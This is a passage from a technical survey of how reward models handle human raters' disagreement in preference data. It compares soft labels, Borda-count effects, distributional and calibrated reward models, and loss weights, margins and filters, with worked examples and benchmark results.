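A real rater who picks "slightly better" probably means that A is a little better, not that a quarter of people would disagree. If all five raters find A slightly better, the average grade is 0.75, although the vote share is 1. If three raters in the medical example find A slightly better and two find B clearly better, the average is (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.45, and B gets the higher reward despite losing the vote. A developer might want that outcome because the minority has the stronger preference. But the label then mixes strength of preference with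 agreement, and sigmoid(g) no longer predicts how raters would vote.

### Results on contested items

Most tests of soft labels involve classification rather than preference pairs. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on three datasets and measured the KL divergence between the human votes and the classifiers' predictions. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels reduced this divergence by 32% on ambiguous images, 16% on politeness ratings, and 13% on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Their abstract gives 32% as the average, but their detailed results support that figure only for the images. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and barely changed on the other two.

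Other studies found less benefit. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested soft labels on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, and found no significant improvement on posts where raters disagreed. With either kind of label, about 70% of the predictions on those posts matched the majority's. We would expect this from the loss, because a target of 0.6 changes the size of the reward gap but still puts A ahead. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which studied sexism in Arabic comments, reports that models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency model at identifying comments that divided the raters.

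An early result on preference pairs was also discouraging. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, each with the examples in a different order, and used the average reward gap to measure how strong each preference was. Soft labels had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs, where the average gap was close to zero. They helped markedly on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, where ordinary training quickly drove the loss to zero and the model picked up superficial patterns.

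But that study smoothed every label by the same amount instead of using vote shares. The slope of the loss suggests why this did so little for ambiguous pairs. When the gap between the two scores is 0, the slope is −0.5 for a hard label and −0.4 for a label smoothed by 0.1, so both push the scores apart at nearly the same rate. A vote share of 0.5 would have a slope of 0 and leave the scores unchanged. At a gap of 5, the slope is about −0.01 for the hard label and +0.09 for the smoothed one, so smoothing narrows the gap. The study therefore provides little evidence about recorded votes on contested items.

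### One score for indifference and for conflict

In Wang and colleagues' example of an ambiguous pair, a user wants an outdoor running routine, and both responses are short questions about what kind of running or program the user has in mind. Few raters would care which one the model gave, and if they picked at random, the vote share would be about 0.5. The share would also be about 0.5 for a question about drug interactions if half the raters thought a full answer was essential and the other half thought it was dangerous.

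The soft-label loss depends on the votes only through p, so it gives both pairs a reward gap of 0. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) make the same point formally in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their model, a rater who likes both responses equally counts as half a vote for each, so raters who are all indifferent produce the same data as raters who split evenly.

When the reward gap is 0, reinforcement learning favors neither response, so the policy's choice depends on its starting tendencies. This is harmless in the running example, but in the medical example half the raters would strongly object to whichever response the policy gave. More votes will not distinguish the two cases, because a larger panel only confirms that p is 0.5. The developer needs to know how strongly raters prefer a response, for example from graded feedback, and needs a reward model that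 can represent this, such as one that predicts a distribution of ratings.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out how a reward model ranks more than two responses when raters have different values. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity or the provision the rater had in mind. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives.

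For a single pair, the loss is lowest when sigmoid(g) equals the vote share. With several responses, each score appears in several pairs, and the loss is lowest when each response's predicted probabilities add up to the same total as its vote shares. Raising a response's score raises all its predicted probabilities, so a response with a larger total of vote shares needs a higher score.

Suppose the medical example has a third response, C, which refuses without suggesting a doctor. Three raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A, because they consider a full answer the worst outcome.

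| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B: referral to a doctor | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B comes first, although 60% of the raters prefer A to either alternative. The fitted scores give A a 42% chance of beating B, compared with the recorded 60%. No three scores could match all the votes. To match the 60% shares, A's score would have to be 0.405 higher than both B's and C's, which would make B's and C's scores equal, yet every rater prefers B to C. If the developer had recorded only the majority winner of each pair, A would have won both its comparisons and come first.

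Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Bachmann and colleagues list the majority criterion among the standard tests for voting rules. Under this criterion, an option that more than half of the voters rank first should win. The Borda count fails that test here, but B is a reasonable compromise that no rater ranks last.

Two other properties are harder to defend. A beats B when the dataset contains only those two responses, but adding C, a refusal that nobody ranks first, reverses their order. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

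The Borda count also doesn't measure how much a response benefits people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Including it gives users an average gain of 3.2 units, but it gets only 20% of the votes, so the reward model learns to score responses higher when they leave it out. They prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

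They also find that pooling works well when the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed for every response. The learned ranking then generally matches the ranking by average benefit. Careless errors may come close to meeting this condition. It fails when a group of raters always objects to medical answers without a referral, because their objections affect only some responses.

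The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, a separate score for every response and pairs drawn uniformly at random. In practice, a language model writes the responses, and its more frequent responses appear in more comparisons. In the medical example, if the model produced many bare refusals, B would easily win many comparisons against them, which would raise its score further above A's.

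## Reward models that predict a distribution of ratings

A reward model that predicts the distribution of ratings for each response can distinguish indifference from strong disagreement among raters, which a single score cannot do. The model would predict a narrow distribution for the earlier clarifying question about running plans and a wide one for a full answer about drug interactions that sharply divides raters.

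### A mean and a variance for each response

Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on the graded labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each response, it outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. They model a rater's comparison of responses A and B as one draw from each response's distribution, and the difference between the draws determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 means the response with the higher draw is slightly better, and a larger one means it is much better.

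The difference is also normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ reflects raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant (0, 0.5 or 1) that they chose using held-out data.

With ρ set to 0, the model might predict the following for two pairs:

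| | Running questions | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response A: mean, standard deviation | 0.075, 0.24 | 0.75, 2.4 |
| Response B: mean, standard deviation | 0, 0.18 | 0, 1.8 |
| A much better | 0% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 8% | 13% |
| Tie | 89% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 3% | 11% |
| B much better | 0% | 23% |

In both pairs, the rating drawn for A is higher 60% of the time, so raters forced to pick a winner would produce the same vote share. The graded labels show that only the medical pair divides the raters.

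Training reduces the KL divergence between these predictions and all the raters' labels. Suppose three of the five raters call the full medical answer much better and two call the referral much better. The divergence is 0.54 with the wide distributions in the right-hand column and 2.55 with the narrow ones in the left-hand column, so training widens the distributions. (Both figures include a small constant that Zhang and colleagues add to every label's probability to avoid zeros.) Because none of the five raters thought the pair was close, an even wider spread would fit better. Small panels can therefore exaggerate the spread, much as a unanimous small panel exaggerates the reward gap.

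A single pair also shows only the combined spread of its two responses. The percentages for the medical pair would be the same if the standard deviations were swapped, with 2.4 for the referral and 1.8 for the full answer. The model has to learn from other pairs which kind of response divides raters.

In tests, this model was better than Bradley-Terry models at identifying pairs that strongly divided raters, and it predicted the preferred response about as accurately. Once trained, it can flag pairs on which raters would probably disagree, even if only one rater has labeled them.

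### Why winners alone don't fix the spread

If raters record only winners, the model has just one probability per pair to match:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the prediction stays the same. In the table, the medical values are exactly ten times the running values, so both pairs get the same prediction. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this scaling result in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and point out that adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the prediction either.

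The constants can even differ between prompts, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. So we can't tell from the winners alone whether the medical request is more divisive than the running request. Zhang and colleagues' graded labels fix the scale, because the cut-offs stay at 0.5 and 1.5, but not the overall level, because adding ten to both means leaves the difference unchanged.

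Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses, recording whether each response exceeds a low quality threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and the full medical answer passes the low one 77% of the time and the high one 46% of the time. The z values for these probabilities are 0.74 and −0.10. The standard deviation is the distance between the thresholds divided by the distance between the z values, or 2/0.84 = 2.4. The mean is the low threshold plus 0.74 standard deviations, or about 0.75. With the running pair's values, nearly every rating would fall between the thresholds, so the anchors rule out the smaller scale.

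The full training loss is a soft-label loss on the vote shares plus the anchor loss, which has a weight of 0.1 in the language-model experiments. Fang and colleagues prove an error bound that depends mainly on the size of the smaller of the two datasets, so many votes can't make up for a lack of anchors.

### Results with anchors

The researchers trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. The votes came from people in three datasets and from ten existing reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The anchors came from the Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek models acting as judges. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models with one billion parameters, with log loss in brackets. The last column covers the three sources of anchors.

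| Training data | Hard-label Bradley-Terry | Soft-label Bradley-Terry | Mean-variance, no anchors | Mean-variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6% (1.13) | 44.7% (0.73) | 48.1% (0.73) | 55.6–67.0% (0.63–0.68) |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5% (0.58) | 72.2% (0.60) | 68.7% (0.72) | 72.7–74.9% (0.59–0.61) |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8% (0.89) | 69.1% (0.81) | 65.7% (0.96) | 70.0–71.6% (0.63–0.73) |
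| PersonalLLM | 68.6% (1.28) | 71.3% (0.72) | 70.6% (0.72) | 70.3–71.7% (0.63–0.65) |

Without anchors, adding a variance did not consistently help. Skywork's anchors gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets, tying with one DeepSeek judge on PersonalLLM. The DeepSeek anchors sometimes did worse than a Bradley-Terry model, and hard labels had the lowest log loss on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, a second preference benchmark, anchors improved on soft labels by at most 1.3 points. Model size also matters. With eight billion parameters and MultiPref data, accuracy rose from 72.6% with soft labels to between 80.7% and 83.1% with anchors, but the gain on HelpSteer2 was under two points.

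Some of the improvement may have little to do with variance. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so its anchors contain information from a stronger model about which responses are good. None of the Bradley-Terry models received that information, and a fairer comparison would give it to them.

The anchors also contain no direct evidence of human disagreement, since each response got one label from one automated source. Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with tied votes, and every pair in RewardBench has a single winner. The results show that the reward models are better overall, but they don't show that the predicted variance is right for contested items. A developer who wants the variance to reflect raters' disagreement would do better to collect anchors from several raters.

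### Classifiers over rating levels

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits a sharply divided panel poorly. If 60% of raters give a response 5 out of 5 and 40% give it 1, the mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 1.96. A normal distribution with those values puts 39% of its probability between 2.5 and 4.5, although nobody gave the response a 3 or 4.

A classifier avoids this by predicting a separate probability for each rating. Zhang and colleagues trained one on every rater's scores in HelpSteer2. They measured how divisive a response was by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.24 in this example and 0 for a response that everyone rates 3 or 4. The classifier was better than the mean-variance model at detecting strongly divided pairs, but slightly worse at predicting the preferred response.

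*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a classifier that needs no new parameters. The classifier prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads the probability it assigns to each digit. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Training raises this probability for the labeled winner. Replacing this training objective with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks.

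The model was trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which record the winner but not the margin. Ratings of 5 and 4 predict a win for response A just as surely as ratings of 9 and 1. The training loss pushes winners toward 9 and losers toward 1, even if the winner was chosen by a three-to-two vote. An optional second stage, which resembles anchoring, uses labels of bad, normal or good to steer probability toward ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. On RewardBench, this stage reduced the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. That test used a quality label for each response as the reference, so it doesn't show whether a wide predicted distribution means that raters disagreed.

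### Diffusion reward models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) uses this method to predict rewards. A frozen language model converts the prompt and response into a vector, and a small network uses the vector to turn noise into a possible reward. Repeating this 32 times with fresh noise gives 32 sampled rewards, whose distribution can take any shape, including one with several separate peaks.

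The main version predicts 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. It averaged 66.2 across five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which learned from the same data but predicts fixed scores. The researchers credit the diffusion network for the whole difference. But they reused the frozen network of a reward model that already averaged 64.3, so the gain over that model was only 1.9 points.

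They also compared the draws with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, a more direct test of whether the model captures disagreement. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others.

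Separate peaks appeared in 38% of cases where helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and in 63% of cases where a response received both low and high ratings. Peaks are therefore a sign of conflict, but a developer who treated every response with several peaks as contested would flag many on which raters nearly agree.

### Sets of reward functions that reproduce the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement among raters with several weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A.

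Two functions are enough for the earlier medical example with three responses. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the full answer first, the referral second and the bare refusal last. The other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks the referral first, the bare refusal second and the full answer last. Together they reproduce the vote shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 exactly, which no single set of Bradley-Terry scores could do. The usual measure of error, the average squared difference between the total weight behind each preference and its vote share, is 0, compared with 0.107 for the best single ranking.

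Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for a given average error does not depend on the number of raters and grows at most in proportion to one divided by the error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that remains. The resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

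A calibrated set could contain a function whose extreme outputs most raters would reject. The researchers prove that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is loose. If the initial error is 0.01 and outliers are defined partly as functions that disagree with raters at least five times as often as the best function does, the guarantee allows the error to rise to 0.12.

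The functions may not correspond to real groups of people. If 40% of raters want a referral on a medical request and 40% want a refusal on a privacy request, anonymous vote shares can't show whether these are the same people. Infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares.

Pairwise calibration also doesn't distinguish indifference from opposition, because it counts only which response each reward function prefers, not by how much. But it preserves coherent minority rankings across several responses, unlike a separate rating distribution for each response.

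### Labels, parameters and computing time

All these methods work best with several labels per item, and five ratings show a distribution's shape only roughly. Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model also needs graded comparisons, and their classifier needs a rating for each response. A developer can save money by sending only a sample of items to a large panel, since the trained model can predict the spread for the rest.

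The extra parameters are usually a smaller problem. A mean-variance model needs only one more output layer. The diffusion model adds a small network, which it runs 640 times for every response (32 draws, each with ten steps and two predictions per step). Using a single draw takes much less compute but lowers accuracy on the second version of RewardBench from 65.6% to 56.5%. A pairwise-calibrated set needs several reward models. Halpern and colleagues also propose training a separate policy on each reward model, then either combining the policies' answers, matching a policy to the user, or choosing a policy at random according to the weights. On the medical request, random choice would produce a full answer 60% of the time and a referral 40% of the time, which may be hard to reconcile with a specification meant to make behavior predictable.

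### Reducing a distribution to one reward

Most policy training needs one number per response, so a developer who trains a single policy must eventually reduce the distribution. That choice can reverse which response the policy learns to give. Suppose the three raters who favor a full medical answer and the two who favor a referral rate both responses from 1 to 5:

| | Full answer | Referral |
|---|---|---|
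| Three raters who favor a full answer | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Two raters who favor a referral | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Median | 5 | 3 |
| Second-lowest rating | 1 | 3 |
| Lower of the two group averages | 1 | 3 |

The mean favors responses with the highest total approval, so a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. In the earlier college-admissions example, it could favor including the financial-aid information. But it assumes that raters use the scale the same way, and a rater who gives only 1s and 5s has more influence than one who stays near the middle. It also hides the conflict again, since the two responses in this example get the same reward although one divides the panel.

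A quantile is the value below which a given share of ratings falls. The median favors whatever satisfies a majority, however strongly the rest object. Lower quantiles favor responses that few raters dislike, and upper quantiles favor responses with enthusiastic supporters. For a normal distribution, the quantile is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so a low quantile penalizes variance. Different low quantiles can favor different responses. With the medical values in the first table, the 25th percentile favors the full answer (−0.87 against −1.21), while the 5th favors the referral (−2.96 against −3.20).

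Low quantiles worked well for choosing the best of several responses. Fang and colleagues found that responses chosen this way scored higher on a larger reward model, which served as the reference. Wang and colleagues improved selection by 0.06 to 0.38 points by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, which gives roughly the 34th percentile of a normal distribution. Both groups judged the selections against a single reference standard, so their results show that low quantiles help avoid mistakes, but not that they settle conflicts between raters fairly.

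A worst-group reduction averages the ratings within each group of raters and keeps the lowest average. It favors responses that every group can accept, and it protects groups that a quantile would miss. If one rater in twenty gave the full answer a 1 and the rest gave it a 5, the 10th percentile would still be 5, but the worst-group reward would be 1 if the raters who gave it a 1 formed a separate group. The method requires knowing each rater's group, which anonymous votes don't reveal, and a very small group's average could come from one careless rater.

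Low quantiles and worst-group rewards can both make a policy too cautious. For example, all raters might give a bare refusal a 2, while 70% give a full answer a 5 and 30% give it a 1. The mean favors the full answer, 3.8 to 2, but the 20th percentile favors the refusal, 2 to 1. A worst-group reward also favors the refusal if the dissenters form a group. If the specification treats needless refusals as failures, the developer has a reason to avoid very low quantiles or to have raters account for unhelpfulness in their scores.

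## Weighting the loss by disagreement

Predicting a distribution of ratings requires a new kind of reward model. A simpler option is to keep the usual model and the majority label but use a weight or a margin to change how hard each item pushes the two scores apart. Weights and margins are easy to confuse because both are smaller for a three-to-two vote than for a unanimous one, but they change the loss in different ways.

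### How a weight and a margin change the loss

A weight w multiplies an item's loss. If g is the reward gap in favor of the labeled winner, then:

weighted loss = −w ln sigmoid(g), with slope −w(1 − sigmoid(g))

A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering the pair three times, and a weight of 0 discards it. A margin m reduces the gap before the loss function sees it:

margin loss = −ln sigmoid(g − m), with slope −(1 − sigmoid(g − m))

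With a margin of 1, a gap of 1 produces the same loss as a gap of 0 without a margin, so the model has to separate the responses further to reach a given loss.

Suppose the developer sets both w and m to the winner's lead as a fraction of the votes. This is 1 for a 5–0 vote and 0.2 for the 3–2 vote in the medical example. The table compares the slopes, where a negative slope means that training widens the gap:

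| Loss | 5–0 vote, gap of 0 | 3–2 vote, gap of 0 | 3–2 vote, gap of 2 | Best gap for the 3–2 item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.12 | Infinite |
| Soft label | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.28 | 0.41 |
| Hard label with a weight | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.02 | Infinite |
| Hard label with a margin | −0.73 | −0.55 | −0.14 | Infinite |

At a gap of 0, the weighted loss and the soft-label loss have the same slope, but their slopes differ once the gap grows. Above 0.41, the soft-label loss narrows the gap again, while the weighted loss keeps widening it, though more slowly than it would without the weight. Under plain gradient descent, an item with a weight of 0.2 needs about five times as many steps to reach any given gap as an item with a weight of 1. It can still reach that gap, because A is still labeled the winner and the two votes for B affect only the speed.

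The margin is even less like a soft label. It is smaller for the contested item than for the unanimous one, but a positive margin makes the slope of the loss steeper than an ordinary hard label does, even on a 3–2 vote. Only a negative margin pushes less hard on contested items than ordinary training does.

### Why weights matter when items share features

Weights affect what a reward model learns because the model uses the same parameters to score every pair, so fitting one pair more closely can worsen the fit to another. If each pair had its own scores, a weight would change little except the speed of training.

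Imagine a crude reward model that has a single score for including a referral to a doctor. In 100 pairs about chest pain, all five raters prefer the response with a referral. In 100 pairs about drug interactions, three of the five prefer the response without one. The model has to use the same gap for all 200 pairs, and the best gap in favor of the referral depends on the loss:

- With hard labels it is 0, because the two sets of labels cancel out.
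- With margins it is 0.40, which predicts that 60% of raters prefer the referral.
- With soft labels it is 0.85, which predicts 70%, the average vote share across all the pairs.
- With weights it is 1.61, which predicts 83%.

This example is the best case for weighting. If the 3–2 votes are mostly noise, a low weight keeps them from canceling what the model learns from the unanimous votes. If they reflect a real difference between the requests, the weighted model is badly wrong about drug interactions, where only 40% of the raters wanted a referral. A larger model could learn to distinguish the two kinds of request, and the weight would then affect the final scores less.

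Weighting by agreement can also exaggerate a majority. On the near-copies of the medical pair, majority labels alone raise the best gap from 0.41 to 0.77. Adding the weights raises it to 1.08, and adding the margins raises it to 1.00. This happens because panels of five are unanimous for A almost eight times as often as for B, and both methods give unanimous panels the most influence.

### Tests of weighting

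Most published tests base the weight on how strongly raters preferred a response, not on how many of them agreed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave each pair a value of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" or 3 for "much better", and used that value as either a weight or a margin. They trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on about 6,800 pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5% with the ordinary loss, 91.5% with the margin and 92.7% with the weight. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, accuracy was 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively.

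These results provide little evidence about contested items, because the researchers had removed nearly all of them. They kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs whose ratings were too spread out or averaged close to zero. In every pair they kept, all three remaining ratings favored the same response.

The advantage of the weight also didn't hold up consistently. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared weights, margins and soft labels on three base models and two datasets, again using graded preferences. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy:

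| Training data | Base model | Weight | Margin | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 80.2% | 72.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 80.0% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr 7B | 78.1% | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral 7B | 75.6% | 72.7% | 69.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr 7B | 73.0% | 70.7% | 70.0% |

On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the margin did best in three of the six settings, the weight in two and the soft label in one. The ranking changes so much from one base model to the next that a developer would have to test the options on their own data.

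Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Afsharrad and colleagues also checked whether the size of the gap between scores reflected the strength of the preference. They froze three of the trained models, fitted cut-offs that turned each gap into a grade from −3 to 3, and compared the results with human grades on 448 pairs. The average error was 2.67 grades with the weight, 2.18 with the margin and 1.73 with soft labels. This fits the slopes above, since only the soft label sets a target size for the gap. A model that learned its cut-offs during training had an average error of only 1.06.

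Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, base the weight on agreement itself. Their method estimates each rater's reliability with a Dawid-Skene model, picks the most probable winner, and computes the entropy H of the reliability-weighted votes in bits. The agreement score s is 1 − H, and the weight on the DPO loss is:

w = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

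The developer chooses λ, which controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. If all raters are equally reliable, s is 1 for a 5–0 vote and only 0.03 for a 3–2 vote. With λ = 1, the 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and the 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Because s is never negative, w never falls below one half, and no value of λ gives a 3–2 item less than half the weight of a unanimous one. This discount is much milder than the 0.2 used above.

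*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts the weight inside the probability instead of in front of the loss. It assumes that a label reports the true preference with probability w and the opposite with probability 1 − w, so the loss becomes:

−ln(w sigmoid(g) + (1 − w)(1 − sigmoid(g)))

An inside weight of 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and a lower one reverses the label, which a multiplier between 0 and 1 can't do. The inside weight and the multiplier also have different effects on pairs that appear mislabeled. If the model already favors the labeled loser by a gap of 5, an inside weight of 0.6 gives a slope of −0.003, so the pair has almost no effect, while a multiplier of 0.2 gives −0.20. With w above 0.5, the inside-weighted loss keeps falling as the gap in favor of the labeled winner grows, so it still sets no finite target for the gap.

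### Margins from estimated disagreement

Early margins came from graded labels. Meta's Llama 2 developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for preferences ranging from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues replaced the grades with the average gap from their ten reward models. That average, and therefore the margin, was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. One pair about studying for a test had a margin of −5.86, which shrinks the slope of the loss at a gap of 0 to −0.003.

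The margin improved accuracy, but a reward model trained with the margin alone still overfitted the noise in the original labels, as the ordinary model did, and its accuracy on validation labels from GPT-4 fluctuated. When the researchers used these two models for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the policy's divergence from its starting model rose sharply late in training. The divergence rose steadily when they also flipped or smoothed the suspicious labels. This suggests that changing the labels improved stability more than adding the margin did.

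Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated disagreement without collecting more human votes. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and computed the margin as:

m = |k − 5| / 5

Here k is the number of judgments for one of the two responses, so a ten-to-zero result gives a margin of 1 and a six-to-four result gives 0.2. The original human label still determined the winner. They trained a small reward model on four datasets and tested it on 150 pairs, with 25 from each of those datasets and 25 from each of two others. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers compared the average estimates with the reward models' predicted probabilities:

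| Test pairs | Correlation: baseline | With margin | Average error: baseline | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several good answers (106) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| From the training datasets (100) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| From other datasets (50) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The gains appeared on prompts with several good answers, where we would hope to see them. But the samples are small, and the correlation fell on two of the four training datasets. The baseline was a publicly released model, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained their own version and searched for the best learning rate. Without a version trained the same way but with no margin, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the margin. There is some reason to doubt that much of it did, because a positive margin in the loss pushes the scores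 on contested items further apart. Any benefit on those items would have to come indirectly, through the larger margins on clear ones.

The formula also ignores which response the AI judge preferred. If all ten judgments contradict the human label, the margin is still 1, so training uses the largest margin in favor of the response that the judge rejected every time. A developer could avoid this by making the margin negative when the judgments contradict the label. The ten judgments also come from a single model, so they can't replace judgments from ten people.

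*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes the margin from the reward model itself. The task is role-play, in which a chatbot imitates a character and raters judge qualities such as how engaging it is. The reward model can still generate text, and the margin is the log-probability it assigns to the chosen response minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. The margin is negative when the rejected response is more likely. An extra loss term trains the model to keep writing good role-play, so that these probabilities remain meaningful.

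The researchers trained one reward model on 4,873 expert-labeled pairs about consistency with the character's background and another on 4,600 pairs about attractiveness. The figures below show agreement with human preferences, averaged over familiar and new characters:

| Training method | Consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Adaptive margin only | 65.0% | 61.5% |
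| Adaptive margin and text-generation term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, plus automatically selected extra data | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The margin accounts for at least about half of the total 13-point gain. The benefit was smaller on general tasks. In training on about 80,000 general preference pairs, the adaptive margin raised accuracy from 87.4% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 66.8% to 68.1% on JudgeBench. With margins from GPT-4o, accuracy was 88.2% and 66.2%, respectively.

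This margin measures the model's confidence, not how much the raters disagreed. If the model already tends to write full medical answers, the margin for A will probably be large whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. The published formula also sums log-probabilities over every word, so a long response tends to have a lower total than a short one. This could reduce the margin when a long, full answer wins.

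### Provisions that receive little weight

Some rules in a specification produce more disagreement than others. Weighting the loss by agreement gives a divisive rule, such as the earlier one about humanity's benefit, less influence than the others, even if the developer considers it just as important.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of items for a privacy provision and a medical one. Raters are unanimous on 90% of the privacy items but only 20% of the medical items, and they split 3–2 on the rest. If unanimous items get a weight of 1 and split items get 0.2, the medical provision has half the items but only 28% of the total weight. More than half of the medical weight comes from the 20% of medical items that were unanimous. The reward model would learn the medical provision mainly from easy cases and have to extrapolate to the borderline requests, where the developer most needs guidance.

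A group of people can receive low weights in the same way. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models on a minority group's preferences and reduces the weight of a pair when a global reward model scores the group's rejected response higher than its chosen one. The stated aim is to learn from distinctive preferences while limiting outliers, but the rule, like RE-PO's reliability estimates, can't distinguish carelessness from a sincere minority view. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* carries a related risk because it assumes that most comparisons are reliable and lowers the weight of the minority that don't fit, which could include every item under an unusual provision.

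Before training, a developer can add up the weights for each provision, compare each total with the importance the specification gives that provision, and rescale the provision's weights to correct any mismatch. In the example, multiplying the medical weights by about 2.6 would give the two provisions equal influence. But unanimous items would still dominate the medical provision, and contested ones would still have hard labels. Soft labels avoid both problems, and a developer can multiply the soft-label loss by a provision-level weight without changing the best gap for any item.

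## Discarding contested items

Giving an item a weight of zero removes it from training. This takes little work, requires no change to the loss, and keeps the reward model from training on a winner that two of five raters rejected. The developer still has to decide which items count as contested, and some common filters don't measure disagreement between raters.

### Filters in use

A unanimity filter keeps an item only if every rater chose the same response, so it becomes stricter as panels grow. If 95% of all possible raters favor one response, a panel of five is unanimous 77% of the time, but a panel of 20 only 36% of the time. A developer who pays for more votes will therefore discard more clear items. With one rater per item, every item passes. A minimum vote share, such as 80%, allows one dissenter in five.

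Neither filter removes every contested item, because small panels sometimes agree by chance. On the near-copies of the medical pair, where 60% of all possible raters favor A, panels of five and majority labels give:

| Filter | Copies kept | Kept copies labeled A | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| At least four of five votes | 42% | 79% | 1.35 |
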